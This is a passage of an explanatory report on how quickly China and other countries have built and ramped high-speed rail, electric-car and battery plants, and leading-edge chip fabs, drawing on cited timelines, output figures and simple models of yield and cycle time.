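On 23 July 2011, three weeks after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then wrongly showed the track as clear. Government investigators found serious design flaws in the equipment and blamed officials for approving it without proper review. More testing could have revealed the flaws, so haste in this part of the programme probably led to deaths.

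The government had already dismissed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption in February. After the Wenzhou crash, it lowered train speeds and paused many projects, and the network grew by only 1,468 kilometres in 2011, down from 2,434 the year before. The longer safety record is good. High-speed trains carried over 7 billion passengers in their first ten years, so the deaths at Wenzhou amount to about one for every 175 million trips.

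The debt is harder to defend. The national railway company owes more than 6 trillion yuan (over $800 billion), though some of that money paid for ordinary railways. Lawrence and colleagues found that the fastest lines could cover their running costs and debt payments if they carried more than 40 million passengers a year. Many slower lines carried 10 to 15 million and could barely pay for trains and maintenance.

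In a 2025 essay, translated in Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer*, the geographer Lu Dadao argues that officials built many lines without enough passengers to justify them. He writes that construction of medium- and long-distance lines essentially stopped after the government tightened its rules in March 2022. The network has still grown by more than 7,000 kilometres since the end of 2022, although crews may have started building much of this before the rules changed.

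Lawrence and colleagues are more positive, estimating that the network returned 6 percent a year financially and 8 percent including benefits such as saved travel time. But those estimates cover the lines open at the end of 2015, which included the busiest routes, such as Beijing–Shanghai and Beijing–Guangzhou. China has since added more than 30,000 kilometres, much of it through less populated regions and terrain where building costs more.

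## How quickly did China build electric-car and battery plants and bring them to full output?

Chinese factories made 1.4 million electric vehicles in 2020 and 16.6 million in 2025, counting plug-in hybrids. Their battery output grew 21-fold over the same five years. The best-documented plant of this period is the Shanghai factory of the American company Tesla, which delivered the first cars made there less than a year after groundbreaking.

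### Tesla's Shanghai plant on several clocks

The dates below come mainly from Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019), Monika's *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (2019), and Tesla's own reports.

| Date | Event | Months from groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla signs an agreement with the city | −6 |
| October 2018 | Tesla gets permission to use the land | −3 |
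| December 2018 | Crews start preparatory work on the site | −1 |
| 7 January 2019 | Groundbreaking ceremony | 0 |
| July 2019 | Builders complete the factory building | 6 |
| 17 October 2019 | The main power supply comes on | 9 |
| 23 October 2019 | Tesla announces trial production | 9½ |
| 30 December 2019 | The first 15 buyers, all employees, get their cars | Just under 12 |
| During 2020 | Output passes 5,000 cars a week | 12 to 24 |

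The 168 working days often given for Tesla's Shanghai plant originally referred only to its power connection. Monika, citing Xinhua, reports that they ran from the application for the electricity supply to the start of transmission. Tesla probably applied in February 2019 (counting back from October), after construction had begun. The text of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* described the 168 days as the time from permits to electricity, but its subheading had them end with "a finished plant". Caixin Global (2021) gave 168 working days as the time it took to build the factory. Forecasts that use 168 days as the construction time are therefore using the time it took to connect the power.

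Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, which is also hard to match to the dates. Tesla announced trial production after nine and a half months, and its *Q4 and FY2019 Update* gives "less than 10 months". The eight months could be the 168 working days converted to calendar time, or Tesla may have run an earlier trial that it did not announce.

The time the plant took to reach rated output depends on the rating used. At the end of 2019 Tesla put the plant's installed capacity at 150,000 cars a year, or about 3,000 a week, but by 3 January it had built just under 1,000 cars for customers, according to Tesla (2020). The first phase had a maximum capacity of 250,000 a year, according to The B1M, a construction news site. That is about 5,000 a week, a rate Tesla passed during 2020 despite a COVID-19 shutdown early in the year, according to its *Q4 and FY2020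 Update* (2021). Reaching that rate took between one and a half and two and a half years from the agreement with the city.

### What Tesla had ready

Tesla already knew how to make the Model 3 when it built its Shanghai factory. It had delivered 145,846 of them in 2018, all from its plant in Fremont, California. It also simplified the factory design for Shanghai, where drawings in its 2019 update show one final assembly line, compared with two separate lines at Fremont.

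The grid company laid 55 kilometres of cable to the site in under six months, almost half the usual time. A local development company got involved early in the project, according to its general manager (Lin, 2019, *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone*). The line also had to supply only 40,000 kilovolt-amperes at first, an eighth of what the full plant would need.

Officials also moved quickly, scheduling ten working days for public consultation on the plant's environmental effects, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*. State-owned banks provided loans, and China had just changed its rules to let foreign carmakers own plants outright.

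Local suppliers mattered more for increasing production than for building the first cars. Only about 30 percent of the parts came from China when deliveries began, and Tesla didn't start making battery packs in Shanghai until the last weeks of 2019. It could open the plant before its local supply chain was ready because it could import the other parts.

Other companies in the area had needed at least 17 months for a comparable building, according to InsideEVs. They could hire the same kinds of contractors and crews, so Tesla's advantage probably came more from official priority and preparation than from Chinese building methods in general. A second Tesla plant in the same district, which assembles large batteries for power grids, took nine months from groundbreaking to operation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025).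 That project was much smaller, with $200 million invested compared with about $7 billion planned for the car plant.

### The earlier ramp in California

Tesla's first attempt to mass-produce the Model 3 went much worse, although the company already had a factory. Production began at Fremont in July 2017, and chief executive Elon Musk wanted to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year. Tesla first reached that rate at the end of June 2018.

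Construction caused little of Tesla's delay. In Nevada, an automated line for assembling battery cells into modules did not work properly, so workers assembled modules by hand while engineers redesigned the line. At Fremont, Tesla removed some of its automation and set up another assembly line in a tent. Musk later admitted that automating so much had been a mistake.

Even then, 5,000 a week was a peak rate. Tesla made 61,394 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2018, or about 4,700 a week, and the quarterly average did not pass 5,000 a week until the second quarter of 2019, almost two years after production began. The rate Tesla reported for Shanghai may also have been a peak. Still, Shanghai's managers could avoid many problems that their colleagues in California had spent two years solving, and measuring the buildup from groundbreaking in Shanghai leaves out those two years.

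### New plants, old plants and longer shifts

The table gives output according to China's car and battery industry associations. The figures for 2025 come from SteelOrbis' *CAAM* (2026), Xinhua's *China's auto output, sales reach new highs in 2025* (2026) and Mysteel. Those for 2026 come from a Korean-language Xinhua report (2026) and Jinrongjie (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

| Year | Electric vehicles, million | All vehicles, million | Vehicle and storage batteries, GWh |
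|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 83 |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 26.1 | 220 |
| 2022 | 7.1 | 27.0 | 546 |
| 2023 | 9.6 | 30.2 | 778 |
| 2024 | 12.9 | 31.3 | 1,097 |
| 2025 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 1,756 |
| January–October 2026 | 14.5 | 26.3 | 2,078 |

Electric-vehicle output grew 2.6-fold in 2021 and doubled in 2022, but in the first ten months of 2026 it grew only 11.5 percent from a year earlier. Battery output still grew 61 percent, mainly because sales of energy-storage batteries had doubled.

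Much of China's growth in electric-car output did not require making more cars in total. Between 2020 and 2025, annual electric-vehicle output rose by 15.3 million while output of other vehicles fell by 6.0 million. Another 3.8 million of the increase only brought total output back to its 2017 peak of 29.0 million. The remaining 5.5 million, a little over a third of the increase, exceeded that peak, so it must have come from new capacity or heavier use of old capacity. These totals can't show how many plants companies converted, because some companies built new electric-car plants while petrol-car plants elsewhere stood idle.

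BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, increased output mostly by adding capacity. It made about 600,000 electric vehicles in 2021 and 4.3 million in 2024, according to Argus Media's *China's BYD posts record-high EV output, sales in 2024*. It stopped making petrol cars in March 2022, but it had sold only about 136,000 the year before, so converting those lines can explain very little of the increase. It built plants in several cities, and the one at Hefei produced its first car about ten months after construction began.

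BYD's workforce grew from about 288,000 at the end of 2021 to 969,000 at the end of 2024, although these figures include people who assemble phones and other electronics. He Zhiqi, a BYD executive, reported that between August and October 2024 the company hired nearly 200,000 workers to make cars and parts and added capacity for nearly 200,000 cars a month. Three months is too short to build a car plant, so most of the new capacity must have come from extra shifts, new lines in existing buildings and plants that were already nearly finished. Extra shifts are also easy to cut, and in mid-2025 Reuters reported that BYD had cancelled night shifts at several factories as unsold cars piled up.

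### Making a battery cell

Battery plants are usually harder to ramp than car plants. A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, and the steps for making one are as follows:

1. Mixers blend a powder that can hold lithium with carbon, a binder and a liquid to make a slurry.
2. A coating machine spreads the slurry on metal foil, which then runs through a long drying oven.
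3. Rollers compress the dried coating, and blades cut the foil into strips.
4. The strips spend 12 to 30 hours in a vacuum oven, because leftover water would form corrosive hydrogen fluoride inside the cell.
5. In a very dry room, machines wind or stack the two electrodes with a thin plastic separator between them, weld on the contacts and close the case.
6. Machines fill the case with electrolyte, the liquid that carries the lithium, and the cell rests for hours or days while the liquid soaks into the pores.
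7. Chargers slowly charge the cell for the first time. This step, called formation, grows a thin film on one electrode that protects it in later use.
8. The cell ages in a warehouse while instruments check whether it loses charge, which can reveal an internal short circuit.

Formation and ageing together can take up to three weeks, according to *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories* (Nekahi, Feyzi and colleagues, 2025). Coating is faster. *Cost modeling for the GWh-scale production of modern lithium-ion battery cells* assumes that a machine coats 80 metres of foil a minute, and *Advancing Battery Manufacturing* reports that the most advanced lines now exceed 100.

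A faster coating line needs a longer oven:

oven length = foil speed × drying time

If the coating takes one minute to dry, a line running at 80 metres a minute needs an 80-metre oven, and doubling the speed doubles the length. A hotter oven dries the coating sooner but can draw the binder to the surface, so that the coating peels off the foil. Finding settings that work takes experience. According to *An Affordable Dual Purpose Spray Setup for Lithium-Ion Batteries*, finding the right slurry for a coating machine can take up to three years of trial and error. Many factories also run their lines cautiously to avoid scrap, as *Opportunities for real-time process control of electrode properties in lithium-ion battery manufacturing* (2025) notes.

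The long waits at the end of cell production need not reduce output if the plant has enough space and chargers. In *Perspective*, a review of battery quality, Attia, Moch and Herring (2024) describe a plant that makes 38 GWh a year, or six million small cells a day. If each cell ages for two weeks, the warehouse has to hold 84 million cells at a time.

Some of the waiting may be unnecessary. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute reported that a much higher current cut the first charge from about 10 hours to 20 minutes, and that the cells then lasted about 50 percent longer on average. These were laboratory cells, and a factory would still have to test its cells for short circuits. But manufacturers had long believed that a durable battery needed a slow first charge, so at least part of this apparent physical limit came from a lack of knowledge.

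### Scrap and the ramp

A cell has to survive every step, so small losses at each step compound. If a ten-step process ruins 1 percent of the cells at each step, about 90 percent survive (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). At 5 percent per step, about 60 percent survive, and at 10 percent, about 35 percent.

Attia and colleagues report scrap rates from under 5 percent to 90 percent while plants ramp up production. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), which covers a newer kind of battery, reports that a panel of experts advised manufacturers that coat their own electrodes to expect yields below 50 percent for at least the first year. These losses are expensive because materials make up about three quarters of a lithium-ion cell's cost. Discarding half the finished cells doubles the cost of making each good one.

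Ageing also slows the ramp by delaying test results. If engineers have to wait three weeks after each change to the slurry to learn whether the finished cells leak charge, they can make only about 17 successive changes a year. They can test several recipes at once and inspect the coating earlier, but some defects appear only in use. Chevrolet recalled its Bolt electric cars, at a cost of $1.9 billion, because a few cells had both a torn electrode and a folded separator.

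The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that most battery plants can take more than five years from the start of operations to approach rated output. New companies usually take longer than experienced ones. Experienced companies also ramp up more slowly in countries with few trained workers and equipment makers, because nobody nearby can quickly fix the machines. China's supply of both gives it an advantage. Learning to run a plant doesn't account for all of the five years, however. Nekahi and colleagues list material shortages and weak local demand among the reasons new plants run below capacity.

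### Why Northvolt failed

Northvolt, a Swedish company founded by two former Tesla executives, went bankrupt long before it learned to run its plant at full output. It raised about $15 billion and built a plant at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, whose first phase was designed to make 16 GWh of cells a year. The plant made its first cell in December 2021. In 2023 it produced less than 1 percent of that capacity, enough for at most about 2,000 cars. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in June 2024 because the cells were late. Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection that November, 35 months after its first cell, and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

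Northvolt had far more orders than it could fill, so slower growth in European demand for electric cars and competition from cheap Chinese cells do not explain its low output, though some people blamed them. Both did make investors less patient.

The machines alone are an unlikely cause of Northvolt's problems, though others blamed them. Many came from Wuxi Lead, a Chinese supplier that also equips successful Chinese battery makers. Northvolt had few people with experience running the machines, and those it had were often technicians from China or South Korea who did not share a language with the local staff.

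The company also tried to do too much at once. While its first plant was struggling, it was planning others in Germany, Canada and elsewhere in Sweden. At the same time, it was recycling old batteries and trying to make its own cathode material, the lithium-holding powder for the positive electrode. The sodium-ion panel warned that it is very hard to prove a new material while increasing production, since either could cause bad cells. In Shanghai, by contrast, Tesla built a car it already knew how to make and at first bought many parts from existing suppliers.

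Inexperience and overexpansion together seem to best explain Northvolt's failure. Its output in the second year was below 1 percent of capacity, far behind even a slow ramp-up. More money would still have given the company more time, and by the IEA's standard three years is early to give up on a battery plant.

### Did overbuilding make China fast?

Critics in Europe and the United States argue that China built far more factories than it needed, and Chinese officials have begun to complain about destructive price competition. The IEA puts the world's battery capacity at more than 4,000 GWh a year at the end of 2025, over 80 percent of it in China. China therefore had capacity for at least 3,200 GWh a year, but it made 1,756 GWh in 2025.

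Prices and profits fell as a result. The Chinese car industry's profit margin dropped to a record low of 4.1 percent in 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Many makers of cathode materials have lost money since 2023 but are still expanding. Taxpayers also paid for part of the buildup. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated government support for electric vehicles at about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023.

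Defenders reply that the spare factories made the growth so fast, and the battery figures for 2026 support them. In October China made 245 GWh of batteries, a pace of about 2,900 GWh a year. That is roughly nine tenths of the capacity it had at the end of 2025, although companies have added more since then. When demand for storage batteries doubled, many of the plants were already built. If companies had waited for orders before building, customers would have had to wait for the plants to be finished and reach full output, as they now wait for gas turbines.

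Not every company lost money from overbuilding, though. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18 percent in 2025 while still growing. Its size and experience probably let it make cells more cheaply than its rivals, so the industry might have grown without their losses.

The case for overbuilding is weaker for cars, because demand at home has fallen. Exports of electric vehicles rose 130 percent to 4.61 million in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026). Total sales rose much less, which implies sales within China fell by about 10 percent. The car plants have stayed busy largely because foreign buyers made up for the lost domestic sales. In April 2027 the government will cut the tax rebate on those exports from 13 percent to 9 percent.

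## How long does it take to build and equip a leading-edge chip factory?

A chip factory, or fab, prints transistors onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. A leading-edge fab makes the most advanced chips, sold under names such as 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre and used in phones and AI data centres. It is harder to build than a battery plant because its machines cost several times as much as the building and work only in nearly perfect conditions.

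### A building designed around its machines

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 chip factories, estimates that a large one costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. Construction takes 30–40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to Semiconductor Digest's coverage of a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz.

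Some of that concrete keeps the machines still. A lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on the wafer and has to line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres. A passing lorry can shake the ground enough to spoil the print, so builders use thick foundations and stiff floors, and often give the most sensitive machines separate bases. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that fabs should stand away from highways and railways but close to an international airport, because most of their supplies and products travel by air.

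The production floor is a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres. Fans push filtered air down through holes in the floor to carry dust away from the wafers, and pumps and pipes fill the level below. A fab can use about five million gallons of water a day, and an on-site treatment plant has to make much of it almost perfectly pure. Builders have to weld the gas pipes carefully and install leak detectors because some of the gases are poisonous or catch fire in air. The largest fabs use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, so builders may also have to wait for transformers. The power supply has to be reliable too. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab in Austin shut down for several weeks, which cost the company over $270 million.

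Crews can start moving machines in once part of the cleanroom is clean. Exyte's typical fab has 2,000 machines with about 50 connections each, for services such as power, water, gases and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections, although Semiconductor Digest gives the total as "over 50,000". If a crew needed one day to install and test each connection, 100 crews would finish 100,000 connections in 1,000 days, and 500 crews would finish them in 200. Adding crews helps only up to a point, because people bring dust into the cleanroom and get in each other's way.

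### Construction times from 1990 to 2020

VerWey used an industry database to time 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took 682 days on average, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas. Only Southeast Asia was slower than the Americas, at 781 days.

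These averages leave out permits and design before construction, and the increase in output after production starts. They also leave out expansions of existing sites, though TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, often adds capacity that way. The sample includes only fabs that had started production by December 2020. A fab begun in 2018 could enter it only if it took less than three years, so the averages for the 2010s are probably too low. Size seems to have made little difference. Fabs built for at least 100,000 wafers a month averaged between 655 and 731 days, depending on the region.

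In the United States, the average time to build a fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. With so few fabs, one long delay can raise the average a lot. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left the finished building empty from 2014 because it did not need the capacity, and started production there in 2020. If the database counts this as one project of about 3,300 days, leaving it out would lower the 2010s average to about 805 days and remove nearly half of the apparent slowdown.

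VerWey blames American permitting for part of the difference between countries. But most permits come before construction starts, which is when he begins counting days. Later approvals, such as those for particular chemicals and gases, could still delay a project within the 918 days, though his figures alone can't show by how much.

### Permits and night shifts

Exyte's figures are more useful here because they separate the two periods. The table uses the version from the Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

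| Place | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

An American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Permits and design account for 8 of those months and construction for the other 11, so faster permits alone would remove less than half the gap.

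Taiwanese crews work around the clock, which American and European crews generally do not. If the job takes 35 million hours and each person works 200 hours a month, finishing in 24 months requires about 7,300 people on average, and finishing in 13 months requires about 13,500. Taiwanese builders also have more practice. Blaschitz said their drawings leave out half the detail in a Western drawing, because the crews build fabs every day and do not need it. Exyte recommends testing a digital model of the whole fab before construction, which might catch design mistakes but would not train pipefitters.

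Exyte's times of 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States are shorter than VerWey's averages for the 2010s, which were 21 and 30 months from the start of construction. Exyte's count ends when a fab can start processing wafers, which may be months before it has chips to sell. Its figures may also describe well-run projects instead of average ones.

In October 2024 the United States exempted certain subsidised fabs from federal environmental review. When TSMC received the permit for its third Arizona fab in April 2025, construction machines started work within hours, according to Zafar in *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

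### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with construction to start in 2021, according to its statement, reprinted by iClarified. It planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The revised plan was to start production in the first half of 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC to Invest $65 Billion for the Development of Semiconductor Factories* (2024). Volume production began slightly earlier, in the last quarter of 2024.

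The table compares that fab with two others. Fab 18, in Tainan, Taiwan, was TSMC's first plant for 5-nanometre chips, the most advanced at the time. The fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older kinds of chip for cars and cameras.

| TSMC fab | Construction begins | Months until ready for machines | Further months to volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | January 2018 | About 13 | About 14 | About 27 |
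| Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | 20 | About 23 | About 43 |
| Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Of the 16 extra months in Arizona, 7 came before the first machines arrived and 9 came while technicians were installing and adjusting equipment, although both fabs used similar machines. This fits TSMC's explanation that it lacked trained people, since slow permits or construction would mostly have delayed the earlier stage.

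TSMC's fab in Kumamoto took longer than the one in Tainan and made less advanced chips. It is still often cited as an example of speed, because crews worked day and night and construction began only five months after the announcement. TSMC had promised production by the end of 2024 and met that date, so it may have had no reason to finish sooner.

As of July, machines were due to start arriving at TSMC's second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027 (Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026)). For the third fab, that is about 29 months after construction began, nine months longer than the first fab took to reach that stage. TSMC was also preparing the site of the fourth, and by early December it had broken ground on the fifth (Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026)). It now plans ten fabs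 in the state and a total investment of $265 billion (Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026)).

The second fab spent a long time without machines. TSMC said construction was complete in April 2025, about 18 months before equipment was due to arrive. The gap may have been shorter, since Manufacturing Dive was still describing the building as recently finished about a year later, and TSMC probably spent part of it installing pipes and cleanroom systems. TSMC had also been undecided about the fab, and its chairman said in early 2024 that the choice of technology and the timing depended partly on customers and American subsidies. Demand for AI chips then grew, and TSMC moved the planned start of volume production from 2028 to the second half of 2027.

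### Waiting for customers

Other companies have delayed American fabs for longer. Samsung announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but it struggled to find customers and postponed production to 2026. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung. Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match spending to demand.

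A company that is unsure of its customers has good reason to put up the building and wait to buy the machines. The building accounts for perhaps a quarter of the total cost, takes a year or two to construct, and keeps its value for decades. The machines account for the rest and lose value quickly as newer ones appear. If demand booms, a company that already has the building can respond at least a year sooner than if it had to build first, and until then it has risked much less money than if it had equipped the whole fab.

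Such delays make fabs look slower to build than they are. Samsung and Intel waited because they lacked customers or money, so their schedules provide almost no evidence of how quickly either could have installed its machines.

### Two plans for Texas

TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab near College Station, Texas. Construction would start in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). Downing (2026), in *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, reports that production would begin in 2031 and that $14 billion is budgeted for equipment, most of it in 2030. Most of the machines would therefore arrive about three years after construction starts, compared with 13 months in Tainan.

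This schedule comes from an application for a tax break, and TSMC has not decided to build, so construction difficulties probably do not explain it. The state comptroller has recommended the tax break, and the local school district will hold a hearing on 10 December 2026 (KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026)). TSMC might still choose Arizona, where it already has suppliers and trained staff.

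Elon Musk plans to build faster at a site in the next county. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a chip factory for his companies SpaceX, Tesla and xAI. Two school boards approved its tax agreements on 14 July, Strategic Partnerships reports. Jin (2026), *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* ("The world's largest chip factory, Terafab"), reports that builders had poured concrete foundations by late September. That was six months after the announcement, less than the 14 months Exyte gives for permits and design in America, although Musk's companies may have started planning earlier.

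The date of the first chips is much less certain. CommercialSearch's *SpaceX JV Eyes New Texas Site for $55B Manufacturing Project* expects production to begin in 2027. But Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) has construction of the first phase continuing into 2028. It also estimates the taxable value of that phase in one of the two school districts:

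| Tax year | Estimated taxable value |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 million |
| 2027 | $109 million |
| 2028 | $2.6 billion |
| 2029 | $6.6 billion |

Texas values property as it stands on 1 January, so the 2028 figure reflects the site at the end of 2027. The $2.6 billion would pay for a large building and a few machines, but not a leading-edge fab. Unless the other district holds more of the equipment, any production in 2027 would have to be a small trial or take place elsewhere. SpaceX's *Project Description* mentions that prototype work is already under way in Texas.

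The announced size and cost of Terafab are also hard to reconcile. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion and the factory will have 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). Exyte's typical fab costs more than $20 billion, and its cleanroom is 430,000 square feet, less than a two-hundredth of Terafab's planned manufacturing space. The first phase's budget can therefore equip only a small part of that space. SpaceX will decide on each later phase after finishing the previous one, and a second letter from the deputy comptroller, Craven, puts construction of phase two in 2029–2031.

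Terafab's owners have also never mass-produced chips. They plan to obtain a manufacturing process through partners, and TSMC said in October that it was open to working with them (ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026)). The closest precedent is Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 that licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM. Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023, started a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July, 22 months after groundbreaking. It plans to start volume production in 2027, so a newcomer may spend less than half of its schedule on the building and first machines.

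### Why lithography machines are hard to multiply

Every leading-edge fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each costs more than $200 million. ASML sold about 40 to 55 a year from 2022 to 2025.

Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so the laser has to be extremely powerful.

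ASML buys the mirrors only from Zeiss and the laser only from Trumpf, both German companies. Zeiss polishes each mirror until its bumps are smaller than an atom, repeatedly measuring the surface and removing a little material. This limits how soon each mirror is ready, but Zeiss could make more mirrors a year by working on more at once. To do that, it would need more cleanrooms, specialists and measuring instruments, and it has to develop some of those instruments itself.

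ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart for transport. VerWey quotes the company's description of one shipment, which filled 40 freight containers and needed 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Reassembly at the factory takes months. Rapidus received its first EUV machine in mid-December 2024 and first printed a pattern with it on 1 April 2025, three and a half months later.

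The number of machines that a fab needs depends on how many layers of each chip it prints with EUV light:

machines = wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer / exposures per machine per month

Suppose a large fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 20 exposures, and a machine can make 75,000 exposures a month. The fab then needs 27 machines, more than half of what ASML sold in 2025.

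ASML could probably have made more EUV machines than it did. In 2022 it planned to be able to build 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but it sold 48 in 2025. Several customers had postponed fabs, so weak demand probably explains much of the shortfall. Like the turbine makers, ASML and its suppliers had reason to avoid building capacity that might stand idle. Now that demand has returned, they can't add the missing capacity at once, because Zeiss has to expand before ASML can.

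### The shortest demonstrated time

Among these fabs, Fab 18 in Tainan was the fastest to reach volume production of leading-edge chips, about 27 months after groundbreaking. TSMC built an older kind of fab in Nanjing, China, in a little under two years. The Japanese average of 584 days is shorter still, but it includes many simpler fabs from the 1990s.

The building at Tainan was ready for machines after 13 months, and installing and adjusting them took slightly longer than that. The machines do not seem to have arrived late. TSMC could order them before groundbreaking because it had already chosen a process and knew which customers wanted the chips.

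Even 27 months may be longer than necessary. TSMC was still developing the 5-nanometre process while it built the fab, and it needed the chips for phones that would go on sale in autumn 2020, so finishing the building six months earlier might have gained it little. The same could be true of its next generation. TSMC applied for a construction permit for Fab 25 in Taichung, Taiwan, in October 2025 and plans mass production for the second half of 2028, according to TechNode (2025). That is around three years, compared with the 19 months Exyte says a fab takes in Taiwan, but TSMC does not expect the process for that fab to be ready before 2028.

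A builder with an existing process, an experienced crew and machines ordered early could therefore probably take less than 27 months. Many builders could not do so at the same time, because ASML makes too few EUV machines. At its 2025 rate, a year's output would equip fewer than two fabs that each process 100,000 wafers a month.

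## Why does a finished chip factory need more time to produce good chips?

A wafer takes three or four months to pass through a leading-edge chip factory, and when the process is new, most of the large chips on it may not work. Engineers then have to find the cause, change the process and send more wafers through. The ramp to full production can therefore continue long after technicians have installed the last machine.

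### A thousand steps in three or four months

A fab builds its chips layer by layer. A typical layer goes through these steps:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer.
2. A lithography machine prints a pattern on a light-sensitive coating, using a master template called a mask.
3. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film.
4. Other machines strip off the coating, clean the wafer and often polish it flat.
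5. Instruments measure the pattern and look for stray particles.

An advanced chip takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more to make, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written when 7-nanometre chips were new. Fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, and the best take 0.8. At one day per layer, the 80 to 85 layers expected for a 7-nanometre chip take almost three months. A 2-nanometre chip typically takes 120 days, according to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025).

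A thousand steps in 90 days averages just over two hours per step, but machines work on each wafer for much less time than that. Wafers travel in boxes of 25, called lots. A lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but the box can't leave until all 25 are finished, which can take 45 minutes. It then waits for the next machine to become free.

Waiting is the largest part of the cycle time. A commenter on the Semiconductor Engineering article, apparently from the industry, wrote that good fabs often aim for a cycle time two to three times as long as a single wafer would need with no waiting. On that basis, a 90-day cycle contains 30 to 45 days of processing and measurement. Each inspection adds time, but skipping one can mean finding a fault weeks later. An executive at KLA, which sells inspection machines, argues that the fabs with the best cycle times inspect more.

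A simple rule called Little's law links the cycle time to how full the fab is:

cycle time = lots in the fab / lots started per month

A fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. Wafers move through a nearly empty fab at close to the raw processing speed. But owners keep their expensive machines busy, so wafers wait in longer queues.

Managers can give a few urgent wafers priority at every machine. Rapidus, the new Japanese chipmaker, aims to process ordinary wafers in 50 days and these "hot lots" in 15. A factory can run only a few hot lots at a time because each one delays other wafers.

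Rapidus's first lot gives some idea of how quickly an almost empty fab can process wafers. The lot started on 16 June 2025, and engineers had results from working transistors on 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Rapidus CEO Unveils 2nm Progress*. The article gives the time as 12 days, but its dates are 24 days apart. The lot contained test transistors, so it probably skipped much of the wiring that a finished chip needs.

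### How defects reduce yield

A particle far smaller than a bacterium can break a wire or join two that should be separate. Engineers measure how often this happens by defect density, *D*, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A chip with area *A* has *D* × *A* defects on average. If the defects land at random, the share of chips with none is:

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

If the chip is divided into *n* tiny squares, each has a chance of about *DA*/*n* of containing a defect, so the chance that none does is (1 − *DA*/*n*)^*n*. This approaches e^(−*DA*) as the squares get smaller.

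| Chip | Yield at *D* = 0.5 | Yield at *D* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | e^(−0.5) ≈ 61% | e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% |
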